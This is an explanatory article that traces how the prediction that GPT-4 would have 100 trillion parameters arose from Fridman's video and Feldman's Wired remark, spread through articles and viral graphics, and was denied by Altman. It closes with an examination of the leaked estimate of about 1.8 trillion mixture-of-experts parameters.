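# The prediction that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters

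## Where did the figure of 100 trillion come from?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. OpenAI released it in March 2023. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras Systems, said almost nineteen months earlier in Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times as many as GPT-3, its predecessor. He was almost certainly wrong. OpenAI has never published the model's size, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the figure, and according to the best-known leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, less than a fiftieth of Feldman's forecast.

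### Parameters, and why their number seemed to matter

A parameter is a number in a neural network that training adjusts. The network takes in text, coded as numbers, and puts it through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the parameters are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. A training program then feeds the network many passages, compares its guess about each next word with the actual word, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The final values of the parameters hold what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar and geography. The number of parameters measures the model's capacity, but it doesn't measure how well training has used that capacity.

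OpenAI's first three GPT models grew quickly. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an overview for the cloud-computing company Lambda, pointed out that OpenAI had hardly changed the design between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It had added layers, widened them and used more text, so it was natural to credit size with the large improvement. When OpenAI asked people to identify machine-written news articles, they were right 76% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-3, which had 125 million parameters, but only about 52% of the time for the full model, barely better than chance.

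Li also observed that the largest language models had been growing at least tenfold a year. At exactly that pace, models would have grown from GPT-3's size in mid-2020 to 100 trillion parameters in about March 2023, which happened to be the month of GPT-4's release. People could therefore find the number believable without inside information.

In the same overview, Li noted that model size had to grow faster than performance. The training text had also grown, from roughly 10 billion tokens for GPT-2 to 300 billion for GPT-3 (a token is a word or piece of a word), so model size alone could not explain the difference between the two models. Later accounts tended to leave out such qualifications. In August 2021, VentureBeat told readers that more parameters meant a more sophisticated model. In the same article, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, an early Cerebras customer, said that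 in recent years more parameters had given better results in language.

### Fridman's brain-sized model

The figure of 100 trillion is a rough count of the synapses in a human brain, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals. Li's overview ended with a comment from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that compared this count with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcaster, listed the overview among his references for *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, a video he posted on 1 August 2020.

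Fridman asked what it would cost to train a language model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. In the transcript of *GPT-3 vs Human Brain* this imaginary model bears the name "GPT-4HB", the last two letters evidently standing for "human brain". The sum is short:

100 trillion ÷ 175 billion ≈ 571

571 × $4.6 million ≈ $2.6 billion

The $4.6 million was itself hypothetical, and OpenAI's real bill was unknown. Li had divided the 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations of GPT-3's training by the theoretical speed of one Nvidia V100 chip, which gave 355 years of work. At a rental price of $1.50 an hour, that comes to $4.6 million.

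For later years, Fridman relied on an OpenAI study of algorithmic efficiency, which found that training efficiency had doubled every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency doubles three times in four years, so the projected cost falls to an eighth over the same period.

| Year | Doublings of efficiency since 2020 | Projected cost of a 100-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | $2.6 billion |
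| 2024 | 3 | $325 million |
| 2028 | 6 | about $40 million |
| 2032 | 9 | about $5 million |

By 2032, the brain-sized model would cost about what GPT-3 had cost in 2020. Fridman acknowledged that this estimate was rough. He assumed that computing needs rise in proportion to the number of parameters. That holds only if the larger model is trained on no more text than GPT-3 was, and Li had warned that data must grow along with the model. Fridman added that the brain might have as many as 1,000 trillion synapses, that approximating its intricate structure might take a far larger network, and that performance follows a power law as networks grow. He said nothing about OpenAI's plans.

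Parameters and synapses are only loosely comparable. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse's strength varies with recent activity and the chemistry around it. Nobody knows how many parameters it would take to imitate a synapse, so 100 trillion could be too few or too many to match the brain. Fridman himself called synapses only a "loose inspiration" for parameters, and members of an AI hobbyists' forum were arguing over the comparison within a week. One thought each neuron was comparable to a complete computer, which would make 100 trillion parameters far too few. Another argued that the figure was too high because many synapses encode raw sound and images, which a computer can store much more compactly.

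On 8 August 2020, a post in that forum thread (infurl, 2020, *Towards GPT-4*) described the subject of Fridman's video as "a hypothetical GPT-4 model" ten times the size of GPT-3. The post left out the 100 trillion figure but linked the video to GPT-4, an early sign of how the video would reach the public. The name "GPT-4HB" had made that link easy to draw. When Fridman interviewed Altman in 2023, he said the comparison graphics then circulating came from a presentation of his own.

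### Feldman's two sentences

The number reappeared a year after the video, this time as a direct forecast about GPT-4 from a man who sold AI hardware. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, while other manufacturers cut each wafer into many chips. On 24 August 2021, Cerebras (2021) announced what it called "the world's first brain-scale AI solution". It estimated that the human brain has around 100 trillion synapses and described parameters as "synapse equivalents". By its reckoning, the largest existing clusters of AI hardware had reached 1% of a brain, or about 1 trillion parameters. Cerebras said its new system would support 120 trillion parameters.

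The figure of 120 trillion parameters referred to storage capacity. Sean Lie (2021), the company's chief hardware architect, explained in *Multi-Million Core, Multi-Wafer AI Cluster*, a presentation to the Hot Chips engineering conference, that the system holds a model's parameters in a separate memory unit and streams them to the processor one layer at a time. The largest such unit has 2.4 petabytes of memory, or 20 bytes for each of 120 trillion parameters, which is enough for the parameter and the working values that training keeps alongside it. Lie offered only a projection of how fast a cluster of these machines would train a model of 100 trillion parameters. He based it on OpenAI's scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its parameters, training data and compute. His closing slides invited the audience to imagine training a model of 1 trillion parameters,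 a hundredth of the size that Feldman was about to make famous, over a long weekend.

Feldman told Will Knight, who wrote the Wired article, that Cerebras had tested the system with "synthetic parameters", meaning stand-in numbers, and had not trained a model of that size because none existed yet. Knight also reported that Cerebras hoped to sell to builders of very large language models and had talked to engineers at OpenAI. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," Feldman said, adding, "That won't be ready for several years." He gave no name, date or document to support the figure, and Knight cited no second source.

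Knight also quoted Altman, whom he identified as an investor in Cerebras. Altman thought that AI could make "much more progress on current hardware", though he would welcome more capable machines from Cerebras. He found it hard to be sure whether a GPT a hundred times larger would necessarily be smarter, but he was "optimistic". This was not an endorsement of Feldman's forecast. A hundred times GPT-3 is 17.5 trillion parameters, less than a fifth of Feldman's figure, and nothing in the article indicates that Knight asked Altman about the 100 trillion figure. The article also gives GPT-3 around 160 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, a small error that suggests parameter counts may not have been checked closely.

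### What Feldman may have heard

Feldman certainly had access to OpenAI. OpenAI was reportedly considering Cerebras's chips by 2017, soon after Altman first invested in the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). During its legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI (2024) released emails from July 2017. In one of them, Ilya Sutskever, another founder, judged the Cerebras design "far ahead" of two rival chips and thought that exclusive access to it would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. The next day Greg Brockman, also a founder, wrote that he and Musk had discussed a "reverse merger" involving Cerebras. In further emails, described in Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras*, Sutskever put negotiating merger terms on an agenda and assumed that any purchase would go through Tesla, Musk's car company.

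No merger followed, but when OpenAI signed a large contract for Cerebras computing power in January 2026, Feldman (2026) wrote that the two teams had "met frequently since 2017", sharing research and early work. So it is quite credible that someone at OpenAI had talked to Feldman about the size of future models by 2021. It is unclear what that person said. The post on the website of Cerebras (2026) does not mention GPT-4, no notes of the conversations are public, and Feldman does not appear to have explained the remark since.

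He may have been passing on a long-term target. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, Brockman described the company's working hypothesis to the Financial Times, whose report ran in The Irish Times as *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*. The hypothesis was that a neural network close to the size of the human brain could become an artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people in all areas. Brockman thought OpenAI was "five orders of magnitude" short of building one, which the newspaper took to mean that it needed a computer 100,000 times as powerful. Applying the same factor to the parameters of GPT-2, then OpenAI's largest language model, gives 150 trillion, close to the usual synapse count. Brockman may not have intended this calculation, but a figure of around 100 trillion would have fit any discussion of OpenAI's long-term goals.

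Feldman's second sentence, which few people repeated, supports the same conclusion. His phrase "several years" fits a long-range goal better than a product released nineteen months later. If OpenAI already had a design for its next model in the summer of 2021, Feldman was probably not describing it.

An engineer may have described brain-sized models as the eventual aim, and an outside listener may have assumed that this meant GPT-4. The forum post of August 2020 contains much the same mistake about Fridman's video. Such a misunderstanding would explain why Feldman was wrong about both size and date, without assuming bad faith. This is pure inference, however, since nobody present has described the conversation.

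A less well-supported explanation is that OpenAI was preparing a model with 100 trillion parameters and later renamed it. This would mean Feldman's account was accurate, but no public document connects the figure with any later OpenAI model.

The remaining possibility is that the figure came from a sales pitch. Cerebras was launching a machine with room for 120 trillion parameters when the largest models had about one trillion, and Mike Demler, a chip analyst whom Knight interviewed, doubted that there was much of a market for it. A famous laboratory planning a model with 100 trillion parameters was the kind of customer the machine lacked. Feldman also used the brain comparison in an interview with VentureBeat about the same launch, where he said that models had grown a thousandfold in two years. All of this gave him reason to repeat a large number without asking many questions, but it does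 not show that he made it up. Inventing the figure would have been reckless, because he named OpenAI as his source in an article for which OpenAI's chief executive also gave an interview.

Altman's financial interest in Cerebras complicates this account less than one might expect, because he later denied the 100 trillion figure even though talk of enormous models was good for the company. According to Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving*, the 2026 trial between Musk and Altman revealed that Altman owned around 89,000 Cerebras shares and Brockman about 78,000, worth roughly $27.6 million and $24 million after the company went public.

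The evidence best fits the explanation that Feldman heard, perhaps only partly, about a long-term ambition at OpenAI and repeated it because it suited his launch. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI ever used the name GPT-4 for it. There is no sign that he took the number from Fridman, since his own company's press release included the synapse count.

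## How did the claim spread, and what did OpenAI say?

Feldman's number spread beyond Wired within days. By 28 August 2021, four days after Cerebras announced its system, members of an Australian web forum were discussing a new video in which Alan Thompson chatted with GPT-3 about its successor. Their thread, *A chat with the GPT-3 AI* (2021), opens with a summary of the video. The summary gives GPT-3 around 160 billion parameters and GPT-4 around 100 trillion, makes the usual comparison with the brain's synapses, and puts GPT-4 a few years away. The figure of 160 billion repeats Wired's error, which suggests that Thompson, or whoever wrote the summary, had read the article. But the summary gives the 100 trillion figure without mentioning Feldman or Cerebras.

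### Altman's answer at the meetup

About a week later, Altman rejected the figure while taking questions at an online meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. JoshuaFox (2021) had announced the event for 5 September in *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup*. About 250 people came, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI*, and most of them belonged to LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI and its risks. Nobody recorded the session, so The Decoder's report relies on notes that one attendee posted on LessWrong.

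Someone at the meetup had asked Altman about Feldman's remark. According to the notes, he answered that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. The new model would probably not be much larger than GPT-3, but it would need far more computing power. A model can need more computing power without being larger if it is trained on more text. Altman expected most of the progress to come from better data, better algorithms and more careful fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to its uses, and he thought people would be surprised by how much models could improve without growing. GPT-4 would handle longer passages than GPT-3, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens, and it would work with text only.

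The notes are a weak record of what Altman said. They soon came down at his request, because he had wanted a more private exchange. LessWrong members then argued about whether he had made that clear, and a commenter in *Sam Altman Q and A notes aftermath* recalled an explicit request in the introduction to the talk. The notes' accuracy was also disputed. In *All of Sean McCarthy's Comments + Replies*, McCarthy was "alarmed by how much they misrepresented what Sam Altman said". McCarthy cited a line about GPT-5 perhaps passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. McCarthy said Altman had been asked how far off that was, and the note turned a hedged reply into something like a forecast. McCarthy thought other points were plainly wrong but did not list them. The note-taker replied that the notes had carried a warning that they were not verbatim, were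 missing parts of the answers, and might contain errors.

None of this affected the rejection of the 100 trillion figure. In another LessWrong discussion, *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, members disagreed about whether Altman had described GPT-4 as a variant of GPT-3 with longer training. Both sides assumed the new model would be roughly GPT-3's size.

The notes were a poorer guide to the model OpenAI released. GPT-4 accepts images as well as text (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe ...'*, Fortune). If the leaks about its size are right, it is also at least several times larger than GPT-3. OpenAI may have changed its plans in the eighteen months between the meetup and the release, or the note-taker may have misheard. The notes are good evidence that Altman rejected Feldman's number in September 2021, but they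 are not good evidence of much else.

### Romero's headline and his corrections

On 11 September 2021, six days after the scheduled date of the meetup, Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, published "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters — 500x the Size of GPT-3" on the website Towards Data Science. The publication date comes from *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2022), a blog's repost of the article's opening paragraphs.

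Romero later described his part in *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, an essay in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. He had read the Wired article, seen that the number would attract readers, and taken Feldman at his word. His article drew about 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches. He remembered Altman's denial as coming soon after he published, but according to JoshuaFox's announcement it came before, so his headline was already out of date when it appeared. Romero also believed that his article had been the only source besides Wired, though the forum thread about Thompson's video is two weeks older than his article.

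Romero knew of the denial for months but did not report it, because Altman had asked people not to repeat what he said at the meetup. In April 2022 he decided that seven months was long enough, and in *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It* he told readers that GPT-4 would not have 100 trillion parameters. His own guess was between 175 billion and 280 billion. The article reached about 200,000 views, twice as many as his first. In it he described the old figure as something "I hypothesized in a previous article", although the number was Feldman's, so readers could not trace the claim to its source from the correction.

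He also put a notice at the top of the 2021 article warning that it was outdated. In November 2022, Romero (2022) rejected the number again in *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley*, but only paying subscribers could read the newsletter's version of that article. When the blog reposted the opening of the 2021 article on 1 November 2022, more than six months after the first correction, it included the headline and several paragraphs about OpenAI's ambitions, but no warning and no mention of Feldman.

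### The dot and the circle

By then the claim was spreading as a picture, in which a small dot stood for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and a huge circle beside it stood for GPT-4, with 100 trillion. It is not known who drew the first version. Romero could not remember when he first saw one, only that it was well before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

ChatGPT brought the graphics a far larger audience. By Romero's count, two versions on Twitter together collected 5 million views, about seventeen times the combined views of his original article and the April correction. Others circulated on LinkedIn and Reddit. On 11 January 2023, Simon Høiberg posted a version on Twitter and promised that GPT-4 would launch soon and "make ChatGPT look like a toy". On a forum run by the education company DeepLearning.AI, a member called Juan_Olano shared the graphic, citing only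 a LinkedIn post as its source. One person who replied calculated that the parameters alone would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each, and said the performance had better justify the cost. People who replied early expressed amazement, and none of them asked where the number came from.

Set side by side, the versions show what dropped out along the way.

| Version | Size of GPT-4 | When it would arrive | Source given |
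|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman in Wired, August 2021 | "about 100 trillion" | not for "several years" | conversations with OpenAI |
| Forum summary of Thompson's video, August 2021 | "around 100 trillion" | "another few years" | the video |
| Romero's article, September 2021 | 100 trillion in the headline | "a few years" | Feldman, quoted in the text |
| Blog repost, November 2022 | 100 trillion in the headline | no date | Romero's article |
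| Høiberg's tweet, January 2023 | 100 trillion | "soon" | none |

Romero blamed himself for the first two changes. He had quoted Feldman word for word, but his headline dropped "about", and his own text turned "several years" into "a few years". The missing "about" did little harm, since a model of 90 trillion parameters would have been just as astonishing. Losing the delay mattered more, because Feldman had spoken of something years away, and by January 2023 people were attaching his number to a product they expected within months. Romero was not the first to shorten the delay, since "another few years" was already in the forum's summary of Thompson's video.

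The changes in wording and the corrections are on record, but Romero only inferred that his article gave rise to the graphics, and he did not point to a graphic that cited it. There is some support for his inference. In a comment under the essay, another newsletter writer admitted spreading the number, possibly after reading Romero's article and then seeing the claim repeatedly in graphics, and reported correcting three old posts. In *Rumor*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, daveshapautomator announced that GPT-4 would be "500x larger" and "available in a few years", which is closer to Romero's wording than to Feldman's. A LessWrong commenter in *GPT-4 specs 1 trillion parameters* also traced the Twitter memes to newsletter writers, without naming any.

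Romero thought people ignored his corrections because posting about a fashionable subject brought rewards and most readers do not look into details. He also thought some may have seen the correction and preferred the more exciting number. These explanations are plausible but hard to check, because nobody measured how many of the people who shared the graphics had seen a correction.

### "Complete bullshit"

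Altman's first widely reported denial came in January 2023, in an interview with StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. According to The Verge's report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, the interviewer asked him about one of the viral charts, and he called it "complete bullshit". Futurism also quoted him as saying that the GPT-4 rumour mill was "a ridiculous thing" and that he did not know where it all came from. He said people were "begging to be disappointed" because they expected an artificial general intelligence and OpenAI did not have one. According to a machine-made summary of the interview, Video Highlight's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)*, he complained that the rumours had gone on at that volume for six months, which would date their rise to the middle of 2022, well before ChatGPT was released.

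On 20 January, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the graphic on Twitter. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* covered both the interview and the parody, but its opening summary gave the rumoured figure as 10 trillion instead of 100 trillion.

Futurism wrote that the graphs were "completely made up". This went too far, since Feldman had named OpenAI as his source. Altman said he didn't know where the rumours came from, which is also a little odd because someone had asked him about Feldman at the meetup sixteen months earlier. He may have forgotten the question.

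### Did secrecy keep the rumour going?

Altman had now rejected 100 trillion twice without offering another number. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI withheld its size. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees end of an era in number of parameters* pointed out that the company had disclosed the parameter counts of all its earlier models. Sutskever told Kahn that OpenAI made the change mainly to keep rivals from copying its work quickly. He expected safety to become a reason for secrecy as models grew more capable.

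OpenAI's silence at the launch cannot explain the rumour, which had already reached millions of people. If secrecy helped it spread, it did so earlier, when the notes of the meetup disappeared. The thread on OpenAI's forum shows how. One member had heard that Altman expected better training but the same number of parameters, and could not find the link "for some reason". Another posted the address of the notes and supposed that LessWrong was having technical trouble. After reading a news report of Altman's remarks, daveshapautomator found the information conflicting and wondered whether "the Cerebras dude" had let a secret slip. With the notes gone, a denial by OpenAI's chief executive looked like one more rumour. Like the original claim, the denial had also begun to change as people repeated it, with "not much larger" becoming "the same".

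The clearest harm from the secrecy was that Romero waited seven months to correct his article, out of respect for Altman's request. It was the most widely read article on the subject, and he knew its headline was wrong.

Secrecy probably helped the rumour through its first months, but the surge of early 2023 owed more to ChatGPT. The Decoder had reported Altman's denial plainly, and members of OpenAI's forum learned of it within a few replies. Romero's April correction then drew twice the audience of the original. By the time ChatGPT appeared, anyone who searched for the claim could have found the denial, yet the graphics spread faster than ever. A true figure might have weakened the rumour by giving people who wanted to draw a comparison another number for the second circle, which Altman's denials did not provide.

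### Fridman's claim to the purple circle

Altman appeared on Fridman's podcast days after GPT-4's release. Auphonic's *Sam Altman*, a machine-made transcript, includes the exchange. Fridman said he had heard that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters and asked whether Altman knew the meme. "Yeah, the big purple circle," Altman replied. He did not know where it came from and was astonished when Fridman said it came from one of Fridman's own talks.

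Fridman explained that he had given the talk, which was on YouTube, right after GPT-3's release. "Perhaps like an idiot, perhaps not", he had called a later model GPT-4 when he should have said "GPT-N". He said journalists had then taken a snapshot of the talk out of context, without a reference, and that he felt "horrible" about it. Altman did not think it mattered in any serious way. He compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for gigahertz in computer processors, a number that buyers once followed closely and now hardly know. He again gave no figure for GPT-4.

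The 2020 video, *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, posted about two months after GPT-3's release, largely supports Fridman's account, but he remembered the slip as worse than it was. In the transcript, he introduces the brain-sized model with "Let's call it GPT-4HB", openly naming a thought experiment, and a few sentences later he shortens the name to "GPT-HB". The transcript doesn't show whether the purple circle appeared on screen, and Fridman did not name any of the journalists. The video itself had a modest audience, with about 213,000 views in its listing.

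Romero's essay does not mention Fridman. He traced the number to Feldman and Wired, and quoted the sentence he had relied on. Both accounts can be true, because Romero was explaining where the prediction came from and Fridman was explaining where the picture came from. The claim that OpenAI's next model would have 100 trillion parameters came from Feldman and reached a wider public through Romero, among others. Someone may well have illustrated it with a frame from Fridman's video, or made a similar graphic. Until someone matches an early graphic to the video, the only evidence for that is Fridman's own account.

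## How many parameters did GPT-4 have?

When Altman and Fridman talked about the purple circle, OpenAI had just published its long *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which left out the model's size. The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the kind of neural network behind all OpenAI's GPT models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture "(including model size)", the hardware, the training compute and the training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against openness.

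Even the graphs give nothing away. OpenAI wanted to show that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, using this formula:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the model's prediction error, C is its training compute, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI fitted to the small models. Publishing the curve would normally reveal C for GPT-4, but OpenAI chose units in which GPT-4's compute equals 1. The curve therefore shows that some of the smaller models used a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how much GPT-4 used. In May 2024, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave GPT-4 a score of zero for disclosing the size of its training data, and quoted the same refusal.

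### What outsiders reported

Ten days after the launch, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) put GPT-4 at 1 trillion parameters. The article is about Musk's break with the company and gives the number in one short sentence. Semafor had spoken to eight people familiar with the break, but did not say whether any of them had supplied the number. OpenAI declined to comment. When The Decoder reported the story, it attributed the figure to the eight anonymous sources, which made it sound better supported than it was. The Decoder also noted that Semafor had broken the news of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and of GPT-4's use in Bing, so Semafor clearly had good contacts.

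George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone, gave a different account in June 2023. In *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, he said GPT-4 was an "eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters in each part, which would total 1.76 trillion. He named no source and said he knew "some rough numbers". In their notes, the hosts asked listeners not to dwell on this part of the conversation because it was "mostly rumor".

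The most detailed account is *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), published on 10 July 2023 in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", which they did not name. Only paying subscribers could read the detailed figures, but someone posted them on Twitter within a day. Alan Thompson, whose 2021 video had helped to spread the 100 trillion figure, kept a copy on his website, in *GPT 4*. According to that copy, the model has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens.

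The same total appeared in March 2024 at a conference held by Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, showed a slide with a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T" (MoE stands for mixture of experts). The label did not identify the model as GPT-4. But Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia who had been OpenAI's first intern, wrote "GPT-4-1.8T" in a post about Nvidia's new chips, which Windows Report quoted in *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). AIwire's report on Huang's speech (2024) stated as fact that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters.

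Nvidia kept using the label, which appears on its developer website as an example of a large model and at the top of a chart of model sizes that Tirumala and Wong (2024) showed at the Hot Chips conference. Nvidia may well have known the truth, since it had worked closely with OpenAI for years. But the SemiAnalysis figures had been public for eight months by then, and Nvidia needed only a realistic model to show what its new machine could do. Fan's post is the closest thing to confirmation from someone in a position to know, but he may have been repeating the leak.

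### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model: it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts uses only a few blocks of them at a time. Both kinds of model consist of a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part relates a token to the text before it, and the feed-forward part then processes the token on its own. A dense model has one feed-forward block in each layer, while a mixture of experts has several alternative blocks, the "experts". With the leaked figures, and assuming the usual design, GPT-4 would handle a token as follows:

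1. The attention part of the layer, which every token uses, draws in information from the earlier text.
2. A small network called a router scores the layer's 16 experts for this token.
3. The two experts with the highest scores process the token, and the other 14 do nothing.
4. The layer blends the two results and passes them to the next layer, where another router makes a new choice.

The leak gives each expert about 111 billion parameters, counted across all the layers, and the shared attention parts about 55 billion. That leads to two different sizes for the same model:

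Total: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 1.83 trillion

Active: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 280 billion

GPT-4 would then use only about 15% of its parameters for each token. Hotz described the method as training "the same model eight times", which is misleading because the experts and routers normally train together as parts of one network.

Patel and Wong gave a practical reason for such a design. To produce one token, a dense model's chips must read every parameter from memory. By their calculation, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could not run a dense model of a trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, the speed they thought necessary to keep up with the fastest readers. They put the limit for such a server at around 300 billion feed-forward parameters. Yet OpenAI was offering GPT-4 at human reading speed, on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. This is a good argument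 that GPT-4 must have been a mixture of experts if it had more than a trillion parameters, but it doesn't help much in determining whether the total was 1 trillion, 1.8 trillion or some other number.

The comparison with GPT-3 depends heavily on which parameters one counts.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4, according to the leak | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | about 1.83 trillion | 10 times |
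| Active parameters | 175 billion | about 280 billion | 1.6 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | about 13 trillion | 43 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 68 times |

If these figures are right, most of the additional computing power went into training on more text. This fits surprisingly well with the disputed notes of the 2021 meetup, which said GPT-4 would be not much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more compute. "Not much larger" would have been about right if only active parameters were counted, although nothing in the notes indicates that Altman was counting that way.

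### Do the leaked numbers add up?

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to test the leak against itself. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token: two to make the prediction, and four to work out how each parameter should change. For GPT-3 the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly the figure in the table. For GPT-4 it gives:

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵

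The leaked figure is 2.15 × 10²⁵, so the numbers agree. But anyone who had the parameter and token counts, or had made them up, could have used the same rule to calculate the compute. The agreement shows only that the numbers are consistent with each other, not that they describe GPT-4.

The hardware figures have the same weakness. According to the leak, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% of their theoretical speed. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format usual for such training. At that speed, 25,000 chips would need about 32 days for 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 32% of 100 days and 35% of 90. Whoever compiled the figures probably calculated the percentages this way and had no separate measurement from OpenAI.

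Two of the leak's figures don't quite match the others. At its price of $1 per chip-hour, 90 to 100 days of training would cost $54 million to $60 million, but the leak gives about $63 million. The copy on Thompson's site also gives 560 trillion operations for producing one token, but a model with 280 billion active parameters would need about 560 billion. The first mismatch looks like rounding and the second like a unit error, and neither affects the parameter count.

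### One source or several?

Hotz's description and the SemiAnalysis figures may be two versions of the same information. Their totals differ by only about 4%. Two experts of 111 billion parameters make 222 billion, so Hotz's eight parts of 220 billion could be the sixteen experts counted in pairs. Hotz also mentioned the number 16, but as "16 inferences", meaning runs of the model. The details may have been mixed up as people passed the description on by word of mouth, but this is a guess.

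*GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (The Decoder, 2023) quotes Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Chintala responded to Hotz's claim by saying that he "might have heard the same", and guessed that people passed such information around but did not want to say it aloud. His reply is direct evidence that the information was circulating, and it makes it more likely that Hotz was repeating something engineers took seriously. But it also means that several people could have given the same number without learning it independently.

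SemiAnalysis seems not to have relied on Hotz, because Patel had published an article on GPT-4's general design in January 2023, before the model's release and five months before the podcast. Both accounts could still have come from the same few people at OpenAI. Semafor's figure of one trillion is different enough to suggest another source, but it could also be a rough version of "more than a trillion".

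The reports are easy to confuse, and Thompson's page mixes two of them. Its summary lists 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4, the total from Hotz's account, but cites Semafor's article, which gives 1 trillion. It also describes GPT-4 as 5.7 times the size of GPT-3, which is correct only for Semafor's number.

Researchers who need a figure for GPT-4 mostly use the leak as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the estimate "Low-precision". It based the estimate on the training hardware and the length of the training run, neither of which OpenAI has published. Lee (2025) used Epoch's database in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* and gave the length as 90 to 100 days, the same range as in the leak. Epoch's estimate is therefore probably not independent evidence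 for the leaked figures. Erdil (2024) also assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for Epoch.

Large errors are common in this field. The loosest confidence label in Epoch AI's database, "Speculative", covers figures that may be up to 30 times too high or too low. But even if GPT-4 had 30 times the leaked number of parameters, it would have 54 trillion, little more than half of what Feldman predicted.

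### Could anyone check?

The 2026 trial between Musk and Altman made many internal OpenAI documents public, but it is not known to have revealed GPT-4's size. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's list of exhibits as reposted by the site techyes, consists largely of emails, tax returns and agreements about the company's founding, funding and control. In August 2026, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, still gave 1.8 trillion parameters as the industry's guess. It also mentioned that Brockman, OpenAI's president, had reposted a message about GPT-4 finishing its training on 8 August 2022. OpenAI evidently no longer considered that date sensitive, but it had still not published the parameter count.

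People who use a model through its public interface can measure very little of its size. For each token, a language model computes a final list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and multiplies it by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because there are far more scores than numbers in the list, the scores from many different prompts follow a pattern that reveals the width. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this pattern to recover the width and the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. However, the number of layers or experts can't be worked out from the width alone, and OpenAI later changed its interface to make the attack harder.

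Prices and speeds are a rougher guide to a model's size. Erdil compared what OpenAI charged for its models and how fast they produced text, and concluded that one of GPT-4's successors was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. His method also requires a model of known size as a starting point. He used GPT-4 with the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters, so his estimate cannot confirm the leak.

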